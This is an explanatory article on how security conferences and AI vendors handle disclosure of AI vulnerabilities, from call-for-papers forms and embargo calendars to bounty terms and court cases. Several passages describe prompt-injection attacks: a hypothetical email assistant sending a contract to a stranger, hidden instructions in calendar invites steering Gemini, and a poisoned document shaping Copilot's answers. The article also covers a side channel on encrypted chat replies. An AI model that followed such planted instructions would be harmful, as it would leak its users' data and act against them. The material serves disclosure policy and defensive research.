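# Disclosure norms for security conference talks on AI vulnerabilities

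## How a talk on an AI vulnerability reaches the stage

Disclosure norms are the rules and customs for when people who find a security flaw make it public, and in how much detail. Security conferences make these norms harder to follow, because speakers have a fixed date, a live audience and strong reasons to be specific. The norms developed around ordinary software. Speakers now apply them to AI systems too, but they don't fit perfectly, partly because developers fix AI systems differently.

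DEF CON, which Jeff Moss founded in Las Vegas in 1993, draws over 30,000 people. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that has a booth there each year, calls it the largest annual hacker convention in the world. Much of it happens in villages, which are volunteer-run areas with their own subjects, programmes and submission rules. The organisers choose the villages separately from the main-stage talks. On the convention's forum, sleestak's post *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!* invited villages to apply before the main call for papers opened. Black Hat, which Moss founded in 1997, is more corporate. The events company Informa owns it and holds it in Las Vegas in the same week as DEF CON, with further editions in London, Singapore and Riyadh. Its talks are called Briefings, and Black Hat's *Briefings Overview, CPEs & Slides* (2025) describes them as vendor-neutral, a vendor being a company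 that makes or sells a product.

Speakers come from AI companies, security firms, universities and government. At DEF CON 34, in August 2026, AI Village, which focuses on the security of AI systems, put staff from Anthropic and Google on a panel with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Its programme also included the security firm Zenity and a speaker from a British government body. *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, a collection of abstracts from the newsletter tl;dr sec, includes talks from Ben-Gurion University and the University of Texas at Austin alongside Meta and the security firms Trail of Bits and HiddenLayer. Independent researchers can take part too, since AI Village's 2026 call for posters made affiliation optional. Companies therefore often appear on the same programme as people who attack their products, and sometimes they present attacks on their own products, as in 2024, when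 Meta staff described how they had tried to break the company's Llama 3 model.

Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller community conference held in Las Vegas the same week. Semgrep tagged every talk using the same list of 27 topics and found that the share about AI rose by ten percentage points. It also sorted the AI talks by whether their wording leaned towards attack or defence. The number leaning towards attack rose from 23 to 47, while the number leaning towards defence fell from 19 to 17.

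These counts are probably right about the direction of change, but the factor of two is uncertain. Semgrep sells code-security tools and sponsored all three events, so it has a commercial interest in advising companies to look to their defences. It also sorted the talks by vocabulary, so a talk on how to stop an attack could count as offensive because it keeps naming the attack. Semgrep counted 105 sessions with AI as a primary theme at DEF CON alone in 2025, yet its attack and defence groups for that year total 42 talks across three conferences, and it does not say how it chose them. Growth in the programmes does not explain the doubling, since Semgrep's figures imply about 1,120 talks in 2025 and about 1,170 in 2026.

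*Postcards From Las Vegas* (Plaskett, 2026), a report by a researcher at the security firm NCC Group, gives an attendee's impression that talks at Black Hat were heavily skewed towards AI in general, and those at DEF CON much less so. Semgrep found the same difference.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that reads her email, drafts replies and can search her files.

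Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a stranger emails someone whose AI assistant can read her mail and files, and includes instructions for the assistant in text she may never notice. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows those instructions as though she had given them and sends the stranger a contract from her files. If the assistant goes through new mail on its own, this is a zero-click attack, one that needs no action by the victim. Cyrus Nikolaidis and Faizan Ahmad of Meta, in an abstract that tl;dr sec reprints, define prompt injection more broadly, as attacks that exploit "the inclusion of untrusted user inputs in LLM prompts" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), and use "indirect" only for the hidden kind.

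A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the worker herself asks the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice, it declines, and she rephrases the request and gets one. Nobody has broken into her mailbox, and the harm falls on whoever receives the invoice. This difference affects which submissions conferences accept. AI Village ruled jailbreaks of plain chatbots out of scope for its 2026 posters and listed prompt injection in systems that can use tools as its first topic.

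If the assistant uses a hosted model, the model runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change it for every user at once. The worker may find that the stranger's message no longer works on the assistant, even though she has installed nothing. Her employer may instead have built the assistant in-house on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, one whose files are public. Nobody outside the company can recall or patch that copy. In either case, the repair may be only a mitigation, a change that makes an attack harder without removing its cause, such as a filter that catches the stranger's exact message but misses a reworded one.

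A researcher who finds the flaw will want a proof of concept, which is working code or text that shows someone can exploit it. For the email assistant, this could be a message to a test account that makes the assistant forward a dummy file. The proof of concept is the most persuasive evidence she can show the vendor, but it would also help an attacker more than anything else she could share.

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI assistant can disclose it in several ways. In coordinated disclosure, she reports it privately to the vendor and they agree on when to make it public. Deadline disclosure is a form of coordinated disclosure with a fixed date after which she publishes, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. In full disclosure, she immediately posts the test message and an explanation of the flaw. Disclosure may also involve an embargo, an agreed period in which the researcher,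 the vendor and sometimes others, such as an email provider, keep the flaw secret. Some embargoes come from a bug bounty, a programme in which a vendor pays for reported flaws, usually with terms on publication.

Finally, redaction means leaving out of the talk, slides or demonstration the details a listener would need to repeat the attack. The speaker might play a video in which the contract leaves the mailbox, with the text of the stranger's message blacked out.

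### From finding to video

The path from a finding to a public recording has seven or eight steps, and at nearly all of them somebody new learns something.

When someone discovers a vulnerability, few people know about it, though sometimes more than the finder thinks. Tests against a hosted model pass through the vendor's servers, and the vendor may log them, whereas tests on a downloaded open-weight model leave no trace elsewhere. Someone else may also be close to finding the same vulnerability, because many people are working on similar problems. The 34 posters that AI Village accepted for 2026 included work on prompt injection through security logs, phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions.

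Reporting a flaw to the vendor is meant to let more people know about it, and more still must be told when several products share the flaw. A Ben-Gurion University team that presented at DEF CON in 2024 had found a way to read the encrypted replies of AI assistants. Its abstract listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Quora and Notion as at risk before the team disclosed the flaw, which made at least five organisations to tell. Vendors may also have many other reports to handle. By Plaskett's account, Microsoft's Dave Weston told the Black Hat audience in 2026 that the number of cases reaching the company's security response team had risen steeply. Some reports are worthless. Semgrep describes a 2025 Black Hat talk in which Brendan Dolan-Gavitt cited the maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source tool, as overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. Dolan-Gavitt's remedy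 was to insist on a working demonstration, which is sensible but means that the most dangerous document in the process is shared early.

The researcher then submits the talk to a conference. Reviewers cannot judge a vulnerability talk without knowing the vulnerability, so the Black Hat Europe form asks for technical details and affected systems, among other things, according to a preparation document from Black Hat (2026). Speakers may add a link to a white paper or slide deck, but the link must open without a login. A researcher who links to a full draft has therefore put it on the open web, where only the obscurity of the address protects it. Some villages, including AppSec Village, which covers application security, review proposals blind. AppSec Village's reviewers see the finding but, according to the village's *Call for Proposals* (2026), not the speaker's name or any personal information.

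Once a talk is accepted, the conference posts its title, abstract and a list of takeaways on its public website. A title alone may identify the target. In one DEF CON 34 title, the speaker announced having taken over the "secure sandbox" of ChatGPT, the isolated area where the chatbot runs code; another title mentioned case studies of Microsoft Copilot. Abstracts reveal more. In its 2024 abstract on Copilot, the University of Texas group explained that a malicious document among a company's files could suppress the correct documents and shape the assistant's answers, and that the effect could persist after the document was deleted. The abstract didn't give full instructions, but a competent reader would know where to start. HiddenLayer was more careful about a flaw in home security cameras and left out the brand, but its abstract mentioned that the cameras had over 100,000 combined reviews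 on Amazon and detected people on the device itself, which must make the brand much easier to identify.

Black Hat lets speakers decline immediate publication, in which case the organisers contact them before posting anything. This is probably the most important choice on the form if the vendor has not yet fixed the flaw.

Speakers submit their slides before they give the talk. Wall of Sheep (2025), the group behind DEF CON's Packet Hacking Village, required finished presentations by 30 July for the August 2025 event and passed them on to DEF CON. Speakers choose what to show on stage and can withhold a great deal. Plaskett attended a 2026 DEF CON talk on taking over a brand of long-range wireless equipment. The speakers explained the protocol at length but withheld the flaws because they were still under a bounty embargo. Answers to audience questions are harder to plan.

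After the talk, the material spreads without the speaker's involvement. Wall of Sheep's terms included permission to record and redistribute, and AI Village archives a digital copy of each poster unless the author opts out. Slides for several of the talks Plaskett saw were online by 17 August, eight days after DEF CON closed. Video usually takes months, if there is any. Redacting the recording achieves little if the abstract described the mechanism in July or the slides on the conference server are unredacted.

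### The calendar of Black Hat Europe 2026

All of these steps follow the conference's timetable, which interacts with the vendor's. The dates below come from Black Hat's preparation document. The 90-day and 45-day rows, both customary disclosure deadlines, show the latest day a researcher could start a deadline of that length and have it expire by the first day of talks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 9 December |
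|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Call for Briefings opens | 189 |
| 22 July | Call closes | 140 |
| 1 August | Earliest date for publishing accepted abstracts | 130 |
| 10 September | Latest start for a 90-day deadline | 90 |
| 25 September | Last day for notices to speakers | 75 |
| 25 October | Latest start for a 45-day deadline | 45 |
| 9 December | First day of Briefings (second day 10 December) | 0 |

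A researcher who tells the vendor about a flaw on the day the call closes gives it 140 days before the talk. A 90-day deadline runs out on 20 October, 50 days before the talk, which leaves time for a late fix or a dispute over whether the fix works. The researcher is free to warn users from 20 October, but Black Hat wants research that its audience has not seen before. This gives her a reason, unrelated to protecting anyone, to keep the flaw private for another seven weeks.

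Suppose she waits to hear whether she has a place and reports the flaw only on 25 September. She may worry that an early fix would make the talk look stale, or she may have put off the paperwork. The vendor then has 75 days before the talk, and a 90-day deadline would expire on 24 December, 15 days after it. She can give the vendor less time, redact the talk or withdraw it. She could have avoided this choice by reporting earlier, since she needed the finding by 22 July to submit it. A 45-day deadline would not cause this problem, because it would expire on 9 November, 30 days before the talk.

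The abstract can become public well before the talk. If the conference had accepted her quickly and she had agreed to immediate publication, the abstract could have gone up on 1 August. By then, a vendor told of the flaw on closing day would have known for ten days. Even if a speaker hears on the last possible day, an abstract published on acceptance is public for 75 days before the talk. Black Hat (2026) advertised the line-up in a press release on 22 October, 48 days ahead, with autonomous AI threats among its themes.

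DEF CON's villages work to much shorter calendars. For DEF CON 34, which opened on 7 August 2026, AppSec Village closed its call on 31 May, 68 days before the event, and AI Village took poster proposals until 14 June, 54 days before. MEACS, a DEF CON community group, closed its *Call for Speakers* (2026) on 22 July, 16 days before. A 90-day deadline had to start by 9 May to expire by 7 August, but AI Village did not open its call for posters until 24 May. A researcher who read the call and reported the vulnerability that day would have given the vendor 75 days before the first poster session, the same margin that Black Hat Europe leaves a speaker who waits for the acceptance letter.

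## What conferences ask of speakers, and the disputes behind the rules

A researcher who reports a flaw late can present it before the vendor has a fix. Conference organisers' rules on this vary. Some require speakers to coordinate with the vendor before the talk, some ask whether they have but don't require it, and others don't raise the subject.

### Black Hat

On its form for Europe 2026, Black Hat requires every applicant to state whether the research discloses a new vulnerability. It then asks, "if applicable", whether the applicant has already disclosed the vulnerability. Only those who answer yes are asked for details: whom they notified, when, the current status and whether a patch is available. Applicants who have told nobody can answer no and may explain why in an optional message to the review board, the panel of security professionals that evaluates proposals. Black Hat states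 beside the question that it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", but the form doesn't make a patch or a report to the vendor a condition of speaking.

Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2024), for the April 2025 Singapore edition, went slightly further than the 2026 form. It asked anyone with a new vulnerability to explain where they were in the disclosure process, including the vendor's response and the state of any patch. It also gave an embargo as an example of why speakers might not want their abstracts online immediately. The 2026 form drops that example and asks for a plain yes or no on immediate publication. The change may just be tidying, but the new wording collects less information from the applicants a careful reviewer would worry about.

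Black Hat asks much more about whether a talk will be new. Applicants must list everywhere else they plan to publish, including blogs and social media, along with the expected level of disclosure. They must also report any change of plan after the call closes. Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2022), which set the terms for an earlier London edition, gave priority to new research, tools and vulnerabilities. Speakers who plagiarised or delivered a blatant sales pitch could lose the $1,000 fee and any chance of speaking again, but the terms set no similar penalty for speakers who disclosed a vulnerability without warning the vendor.

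The disclosure question probably still has some effect. Review board members often send applicants questions, according to the 2022 call, and an applicant who admits that the vendor doesn't know about the vulnerability is likely to get one. Applicants therefore have a reason to report it before they apply. Outsiders can't tell how often a missing report leads to a rejection.

### DEF CON and its villages

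In its call for the 2011 convention, DEF CON (2011) said it preferred material such as "Ø-day attacks (with responsible disclosure)". A zero-day attack uses a flaw that the vendor has not fixed and may not know about. Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated disclosure, and some organisers have moved away from it: Black Hat used both terms in a heading in 2021 and only "coordinated" in its 2022 call. DEF CON did not define the phrase, but presumably it meant that the vendor should hear about the flaw before the audience did. Accepted speakers could change their talks until the last minute as long as they didn't depart from what DEF CON had accepted, so they could remove a detail late. DEF CON may have changed its terms in the fifteen years since.

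*The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* is DEF CON Franklin's digest of the 2024 convention, which DEF CON produced with the University of Chicago. In the introduction, the security consultant Adam Shostack writes that researchers had disclosed the featured vulnerabilities in advance, "when appropriate", to someone who could fix them. The qualifier leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. Shostack also describes an audience that expects demonstrations and proofs and can demand them aggressively, which makes it harder for a speaker to hold anything back.

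The villages set their own terms. MEACS, the DEF CON community for security professionals with roots in the Middle East and Africa, requires vulnerability research to follow responsible disclosure, and its reviewers consider disclosure compliance when they judge submissions. It refuses material under a non-disclosure agreement or embargo that the speaker cannot clear before the event. But MEACS doesn't ask for evidence of compliance. It asks speakers for items such as a title, an outline, audio-visual needs and previous presentations, but not for the date they notified the vendor.

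Wall of Sheep did not mention disclosure to vendors in its 2025 call for speakers at the Packet Hacking Village. Speakers had to supply a bibliography, and those under 13 needed a parent's consent. The organisers invited speakers to email proof-of-concept material to help them choose talks. Their suggested topics included ways of bypassing AI vision, so an attack on an AI product would have been welcome. They preferred recorded demonstrations to live ones. They gave no reason, but a recording lets a speaker check for details she meant to hide.

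Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the email assistant has told the vendor, which still has not fixed it. Black Hat would let her apply if she answered its questions honestly, and Wall of Sheep would not ask. MEACS would refuse the talk if she had promised the vendor silence until a fix arrived, as she might have done by accepting a bug bounty. If she had promised nothing, she would only have to meet its responsible disclosure requirement. A reviewer who accepts deadlines could pass her, but one who thinks the vendor should fix the flaw first could reject her. The embargo rule is hardest on researchers who agreed to what the vendor wanted. It is defensible, because a conference should not help anyone break a promise, but it also gives researchers a reason not to agree to an embargo.

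### Academic venues

WOOT, an academic security conference run by the computing association USENIX, is devoted to attack research and lists large language models among its topics. The *WOOT '25 Call for Papers* requires authors who write about a vulnerability to discuss in detail what they have done or plan to do about it, such as telling the vendor. The programme committee can reject a paper that neglects the possible harms, however good the science is. Authors may submit before disclosing the vulnerability if they plan to disclose it, and the organisers do not require a fix.

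WOOT's organisers also expect authors to put the protection of users first, which usually means telling vendors and "avoiding lengthy disclosure windows". An author who had kept quiet for a year at a vendor's request would have to explain the delay. WOOT won't consider papers submitted with non-disclosure forms.

The USENIX Security Symposium made a discussion of ethics mandatory for 2025. That year it issued new ethics guidelines and gave authors an extra page for the discussion. Its 2026 call for papers again includes ethics guidelines, next to a section on submitting machine-learning work.

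Authors also had to use the extra page in 2025 to show that they complied with a new open-science policy, which required them to make their results public or explain why they couldn't. WOOT similarly expects authors to publish source code and data where possible, and to justify any exceptions. An author who wants to withhold the text of a prompt injection must therefore justify the omission in writing, whereas Black Hat does not ask its speakers for a reason. Academic organisers have a good reason for the rule, because they want other researchers to be able to repeat the work, but it puts the burden of justification on authors who redact.

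A researcher can take the same attack to both Black Hat and WOOT, filling in a short field for one and writing a reasoned statement for the other. WOOT does not treat a Black Hat talk as previous publication and encourages people to submit such work. It also has a track for newcomers from outside academia, in which an experienced researcher may help them turn a talk into a paper.

The table puts the venues in rough order, starting with those that demand most.

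| Venue | What organisers ask | What they require | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025 | How the authors dealt with ethics and open science | A written discussion of both | Peer reviewers |
| WOOT 2025 | What the authors did, or will do, about the flaw | A detailed account in the paper; no fix needed | Programme committee, which can reject on this ground |
| MEACS, DEF CON 34 (2026) | No questions about vendor dates | Responsible disclosure; no uncleared embargo | MEACS reviewers, as one criterion among several |
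| DEF CON main call, 2011 | Preference for zero-day attacks "with responsible disclosure" | No stated proof of disclosure | DEF CON's organisers, who screen talks |
| Black Hat Europe 2026 | Whether the flaw is new and disclosed; vendor dates; patch status; whether the abstract can go online at once | Answers about the flaw; neither a vendor report nor a patch | Review board |
| Packet Hacking Village, DEF CON 33 (2025) | Nothing about vendors | Nothing about vendors | Nobody |

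Even the stricter organisers rely mostly on what the speaker tells them. WOOT's reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, so WOOT tells authors to leave out CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for known flaws, which could reveal who they are. Reviewers therefore cannot look up the record to see whether the vendor knows about the flaw. They also cannot easily ask the vendor, because WOOT's committee must keep submissions confidential and asking might reveal the flaw to the vendor. Black Hat's 2022 call describes a similar confidentiality agreement for its board.

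### Questions written for software

The questions on these forms fit ordinary software better than AI systems. The flaw in the email assistant might be in the model, in the product built around it or in both, so the researcher may need to notify two companies. She may not know whether a patch exists, because the vendor can change a hosted model without announcing it, and people disagree about what counts as a fix.

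Proof is also harder to judge for AI flaws. Black Hat asks applicants what the audience will see that shows the findings hold up. For most software flaws one working demonstration is enough, but an AI model may resist an attack nine times and give way on the tenth. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, argues in the almanack that a report of an AI flaw should be a narrative with statistical proof that the defences are too easy to break. He expects models always to have exploitable weaknesses, so he thinks AI security should aim to make each break expensive and short-lived. Neither Black Hat nor MEACS asks applicants how often an attack succeeds, though a reviewer would learn more from that number than from a video of one success.

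At some DEF CON events, the organisers have arranged disclosure themselves. Schneier (2023), in *AI Hacking Village at DEF CON This Year*, noted that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would open their models to attack that summer, and that any bugs would go through standard responsible disclosure. AI Village ran a second exercise in 2024. Nearly 500 people took part, the model makers gave them feedback on their reports, and the village paid $7,850 in bounties to 48 of them. DEF CON Franklin quotes Cattell as hoping to expand this into a full coordinated disclosure programme for AI models.

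An event like this makes disclosure much easier for the speaker, because the vendor has agreed to the test and is waiting for the results. But it covers only companies that agree to take part. Someone who breaks a deployed assistant on her own still has to find the right person to tell. AI Village sought independent work like hers for its 2026 posters, inviting findings from "actually attacking deployed systems".

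### Three disputes that reached the courts

Organisers have good reason to want to know what the vendor thinks, because in three well-known cases between 2005 and 2013, a company or public body went to court over a conference talk or paper.

In July 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at the firm Internet Security Systems, planned to show a Black Hat audience that attackers could run their own code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but it and his employer agreed to stop the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, and the two companies sued him and Black Hat. He settled within days and agreed not to present the material again, but copies of the slides spread online. The organisers could not have anticipated the dispute by asking only whether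 the flaw was patched, because Lynn's technique could also help attackers exploit other flaws in the same routers.

In August 2008, three students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were due to explain at DEF CON how to defeat the fare cards on Boston's subway. They had advertised the talk with a promise of free rides for life. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and a federal judge ordered the students not to give it. The students, represented by EFF, cancelled. By then DEF CON had handed out their slides on a disc, and the authority had filed their confidential report in the public court record. The report contained more detail than the slides. About ten days later, a second judge let the order lapse. He doubted that the federal computer-crime law covered a talk to an audience.

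The third case concerned a paper for USENIX Security 2013. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands had worked out the secret algorithm in a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. They had told the chip's maker months ahead. Volkswagen, which used the chip in many of its models, asked the High Court in England to stop publication, and the court granted a temporary injunction. Volkswagen would have accepted a version without the sensitive parts, but the researchers refused. After long negotiations, the paper appeared at the same conference in 2015 with one sentence removed.

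The last case went best for the company, probably mainly because of timing. The injunction came before the paper was published and delayed it by two years. Cisco and the transit authority acted after the organisers had printed books or handed out discs, and they drew more attention to the material they wanted to suppress. A speaker who agrees to immediate publication of her abstract gives the vendor earlier warning and more time to object, but she also makes the finding harder to suppress.

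All of the researchers had given the vendor or operator some notice, though the students had met the transit authority only days before their talk. Notice alone therefore doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and it may give the vendor time to prepare one. It did help the researchers defend their conduct, and Garcia's group had the stronger position because it gave much longer notice.

It is unclear how much these cases shaped the current rules. Black Hat's 2022 terms do not mention a lawsuit, but they put legal advice under the heading of coordinated disclosure, which suggests the organisers saw an unhappy vendor as a legal risk as well as an ethical concern.

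### Legal help, and the organiser's right to withdraw a talk

In the 2022 call, Black Hat described a "strong partnership" with EFF, whose lawyers gave speakers free advice on the legality of research or data they planned to present. On an earlier page, from around 2017, EFF said all its legal consultations were free and invited researchers to write in if they feared a legal threat from a vendor. It added that Kurt Opsahl, then its general counsel, had helped conference speakers since DEF CON met at the Alexis Park, an earlier venue.

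EFF still offers help, but it's less clear whether its formal arrangement with Black Hat continues. Before the Las Vegas conferences of August 2026, EFF (2026) invited anyone with legal concerns about a talk or sensitive research to email a short summary at any time. EFF promised to do its best to connect people with the right resources, but didn't promise to represent them. It didn't mention a partnership with Black Hat or repeat that the advice was free. Black Hat's 2026 preparation document doesn't mention legal advice either, although it refers applicants to separate terms.

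A speaker with an AI finding may need legal advice earlier than she thinks. In the United States, a researcher who takes apart a product she owns faces questions such as whether she broke a digital lock, the subject of a law that an EFF attorney explained to election-security researchers at DEF CON in 2026. A researcher who attacks a hosted assistant works on the vendor's own computers, usually through an account whose terms she accepted. The vendor could plausibly complain about a breach of contract or unauthorised access, whatever she later says on stage. She would do better to ask a lawyer before testing, or at least before the conference publishes her abstract.

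The organisers can also cancel the talk. In its 2022 terms, Black Hat reserved the right "to rescind an accepted submission without reason". SecTor, a Toronto conference whose call appears on Black Hat's website, has the same clause. Organisers need some power like this, for instance when a speaker turns out to have invented a result. But the wording would also let them drop a talk because a vendor had complained, and the published terms include no appeal for the speaker. Black Hat states that it chooses talks on quality, independently of sponsorship, which gives some protection against a sponsor who wants a talk on the programme but less against a company that wants one removed.

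If Black Hat dropped her talk, the researcher with the email assistant could still publish elsewhere, unless she had signed an agreement not to. She would lose the audience and the date, and perhaps her employer's support. Lynn's experience suggests that a vendor may find an employer easier to persuade than a conference, because the employer often does business with the vendor. Speakers on AI flaws who work for security firms or AI companies could face the same pressure.

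Outsiders can't easily tell how often pressure from vendors stops or changes AI talks. Organisers don't have to explain why a talk was cancelled, and a speaker who has settled with a vendor may have agreed not to discuss it. A talk withdrawn after a lawyer's letter therefore looks much like one cancelled because the speaker fell ill, and any count of publicised cases would probably be too low. Cases where a speaker removes a slide or renames a product under pressure would be even harder to detect, because the talk goes ahead and the audience never sees the earlier version.

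## The case for speaking only after a fix is deployed

A researcher can avoid most disputes with a vendor by waiting to speak until the vendor has fixed the flaw. Some people think she also owes this to the public, because users should not be harmed by her talk. The office workers who rely on the email assistant did not build it and cannot repair it, and few of them will ever hear about a conference talk. If she demonstrates the attack while it still works, she shows attackers how to read those workers' mail without telling the workers anything they can use.

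The argument seems stronger for AI products. Vendors of ordinary software often depend on customers to install a patch, and some take months, but the vendor of a hosted model can fix it directly. In early 2024 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also runs AI models for customers, changed its own service to fix the flaw that the Ben-Gurion University team had found in encrypted assistant replies. According to Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, customers did not have to do anything. If fixes are that easy to deploy, a researcher who waits gives up a few weeks or months and spares every user the risk of early disclosure.

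### What vendors ask of researchers

OpenAI asks people who report a flaw not to share or publicise the details while it works on a fix, however long that takes. In return, it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and promises to treat them as confidential.

Anthropic's request is milder. It states in the rules of its security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies, that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing, to prevent harm to its customers and others. Anthropic uses similar wording for its unpaid reporting programme and adds that researchers are free to report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful because one AI flaw often turns up in several products. Coordinating the timing doesn't necessarily mean waiting for a fix, but a vendor with no fix ready is unlikely to suggest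 an early date. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for outside researchers dates from February 2025.

Google asked for 90 days to fix the Gemini flaw described below. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, and paid the finders a bounty before they presented the flaw in 2025, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s* (2025). The finders said the fix stopped only the prompts they had used.

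When OpenAI and Anthropic find flaws in other companies' software, they reserve more freedom for themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable. OpenAI publishes when the vendor gives permission, when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or when publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. It may also publish if the vendor doesn't reply or disagrees about how serious the flaw is. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic aims to share details 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or once a patch is out, unless it sees a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

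So neither company, when it finds a flaw, accepts that the vendor can keep it secret for good by failing to fix it. OpenAI said in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it wrote its policy because its AI systems had already found zero-day flaws in other people's software and it expected them to find more. A researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the exceptions that OpenAI allows itself.

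### When silence is part of a contract

A researcher who accepts a bug bounty's terms on publication can get money and legal protection in return. In 2024, OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000, along with safe harbour, which is generally a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. If she breaks the terms, she risks losing both. She can refuse the bounty and keep her freedom to publish, but then she has no such promise if the vendor dislikes her talk.

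Jailbreaks can come with much stricter disclosure terms than ordinary bugs. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part. They may not reveal any jailbreak or vulnerability without Anthropic's express consent, "even resolved ones", nor the set of questions that Anthropic uses for testing. A participant who wanted to describe her findings at DEF CON would therefore need permission even if Anthropic had already fixed the problem. If she had reported an ordinary security flaw to Anthropic, she would only have had to agree on a publication date.

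The difference may have a good explanation. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on a competitor's, or on the same model after some rewording. Some jailbreaks could also do much more harm than a leaked mailbox. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) invites reports of universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. Universal jailbreaks reliably get past the company's safeguards across many harmful questions, and few people would want a speaker to show a working example. But these risks are a stronger reason to withhold a jailbreak's text than to stop a speaker from reporting that the safeguards had failed and how often.

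The agreement also binds only the people who sign it. Researchers who find a jailbreak outside the programme may have accepted other terms when they opened their accounts, but Anthropic may still have less control over them than over participants, whom it knows better.

OpenAI also separates the two kinds of finding. It refers people who find security flaws to its bug bounty rules and runs a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. A separate programme doesn't necessarily mean stricter secrecy, so Anthropic's terms for jailbreaks may not be typical of the industry.

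Companies sometimes relax these agreements. In May 2026, Anthropic loosened the ones covering flaws that its partners found with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding them. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the partners had first asked for confidentiality and that Anthropic had since adapted the terms so they could share key information widely. The partners got more freedom because Anthropic agreed to it, and a lone speaker has much less bargaining power.

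### Three talks and their dates

For each of three talks, the table shows when vendors learned of the flaws, when they fixed them and when the speakers presented them. In the third talk, OpenAI presented a flaw in another company's product.

| Subject of the talk | Report to the vendor | Fix | First publication | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to Google's Gemini | 22 February 2025 | In place by 26 June 2025, according to Google | August 2025 | Black Hat, 6–7 August 2025 |
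| Side channel in encrypted AI chats | About 1 February 2024 | OpenAI and Cloudflare by mid-March 2024; Microsoft promised one; four vendors did not reply | 14 March 2024 | DEF CON, 11 August 2024 |
| Flaw in Artifactory, used by OpenAI's models | By 21 July 2026 | By 29 July 2026 | 28 July 2026, when OpenAI named the product | Black Hat, 5 August 2026 |

### "Invitation Is All You Need"

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 prompt injection attacks on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, delivered through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The injections reached Gemini when the victim asked about her calendar, mail or files. Testing on their own accounts, the researchers made Gemini delete calendar events, leak emails, open the windows of a flat with connected devices and stream video of the user over Zoom. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed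 as high or critical risk.

The researchers reported all this through Google's bounty programme and separately asked a few Google employees to pass it to the right people. The 90 days Google had asked for ran out on 23 May, but the researchers didn't present the work until Black Hat, at least 165 days after the report and 75 days after that deadline. Semgrep lists the talk among its favourites of that year.

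Google used the time to make Gemini ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, handle suspicious links more strictly and detect hidden instructions better. It also reran the original attacks, with variations, to check the defences. After that, the researchers had less reason to withhold details, and their paper includes the wording of some of the malicious messages. Waiting has the same advantage for a speaker, who can then show an audience exactly how the attack worked.

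The evidence that the defences worked comes mostly from Google. Nassi and colleagues estimate that good countermeasures would reduce the risk to between very low and medium, but they based this on scoring defences they recommend, not on attacking the improved Gemini again. Google also asked them to include its response in the paper, in which the company called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 attacks working on its products. Readers can at least compare that response with the researchers' own account, printed next to it.

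One detail of the case weakens the general argument for waiting. Google wrote that it had sped up work already in progress "in preparation for the coordinated disclosure", so pressure from the approaching publication probably hurried it. A researcher who promises to wait as long as the vendor likes gives up that pressure.

Users could also have taken some steps to protect themselves. The researchers advise people to review their assistant's permissions and cut them back, and someone who had known about the attack in February could have disconnected Gemini from her calendar the same day. The researchers don't think vendors can rely on this, because most users aren't security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant. They're probably right about most people, but a company with its own security team is better able to act. For five months, such a company could do nothing about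 the risk because it didn't know about it.

### One flaw in a dozen products

AI assistants usually send their replies in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a word long, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text of each token but not its length. An eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network can record the sequence of lengths and use a language model to guess the sentences that fit. This is a side-channel attack, which uses information a system reveals as it works to infer something secret. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 53%. The Ben-Gurion team also reported the flaw to Cloudflare.

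In the first version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues listed 12 vendors whose products were vulnerable or possibly vulnerable, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare. They contacted the vendors at about the time they submitted the paper, on 1 February 2024, and made the flaw public six weeks later. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid them bounties.

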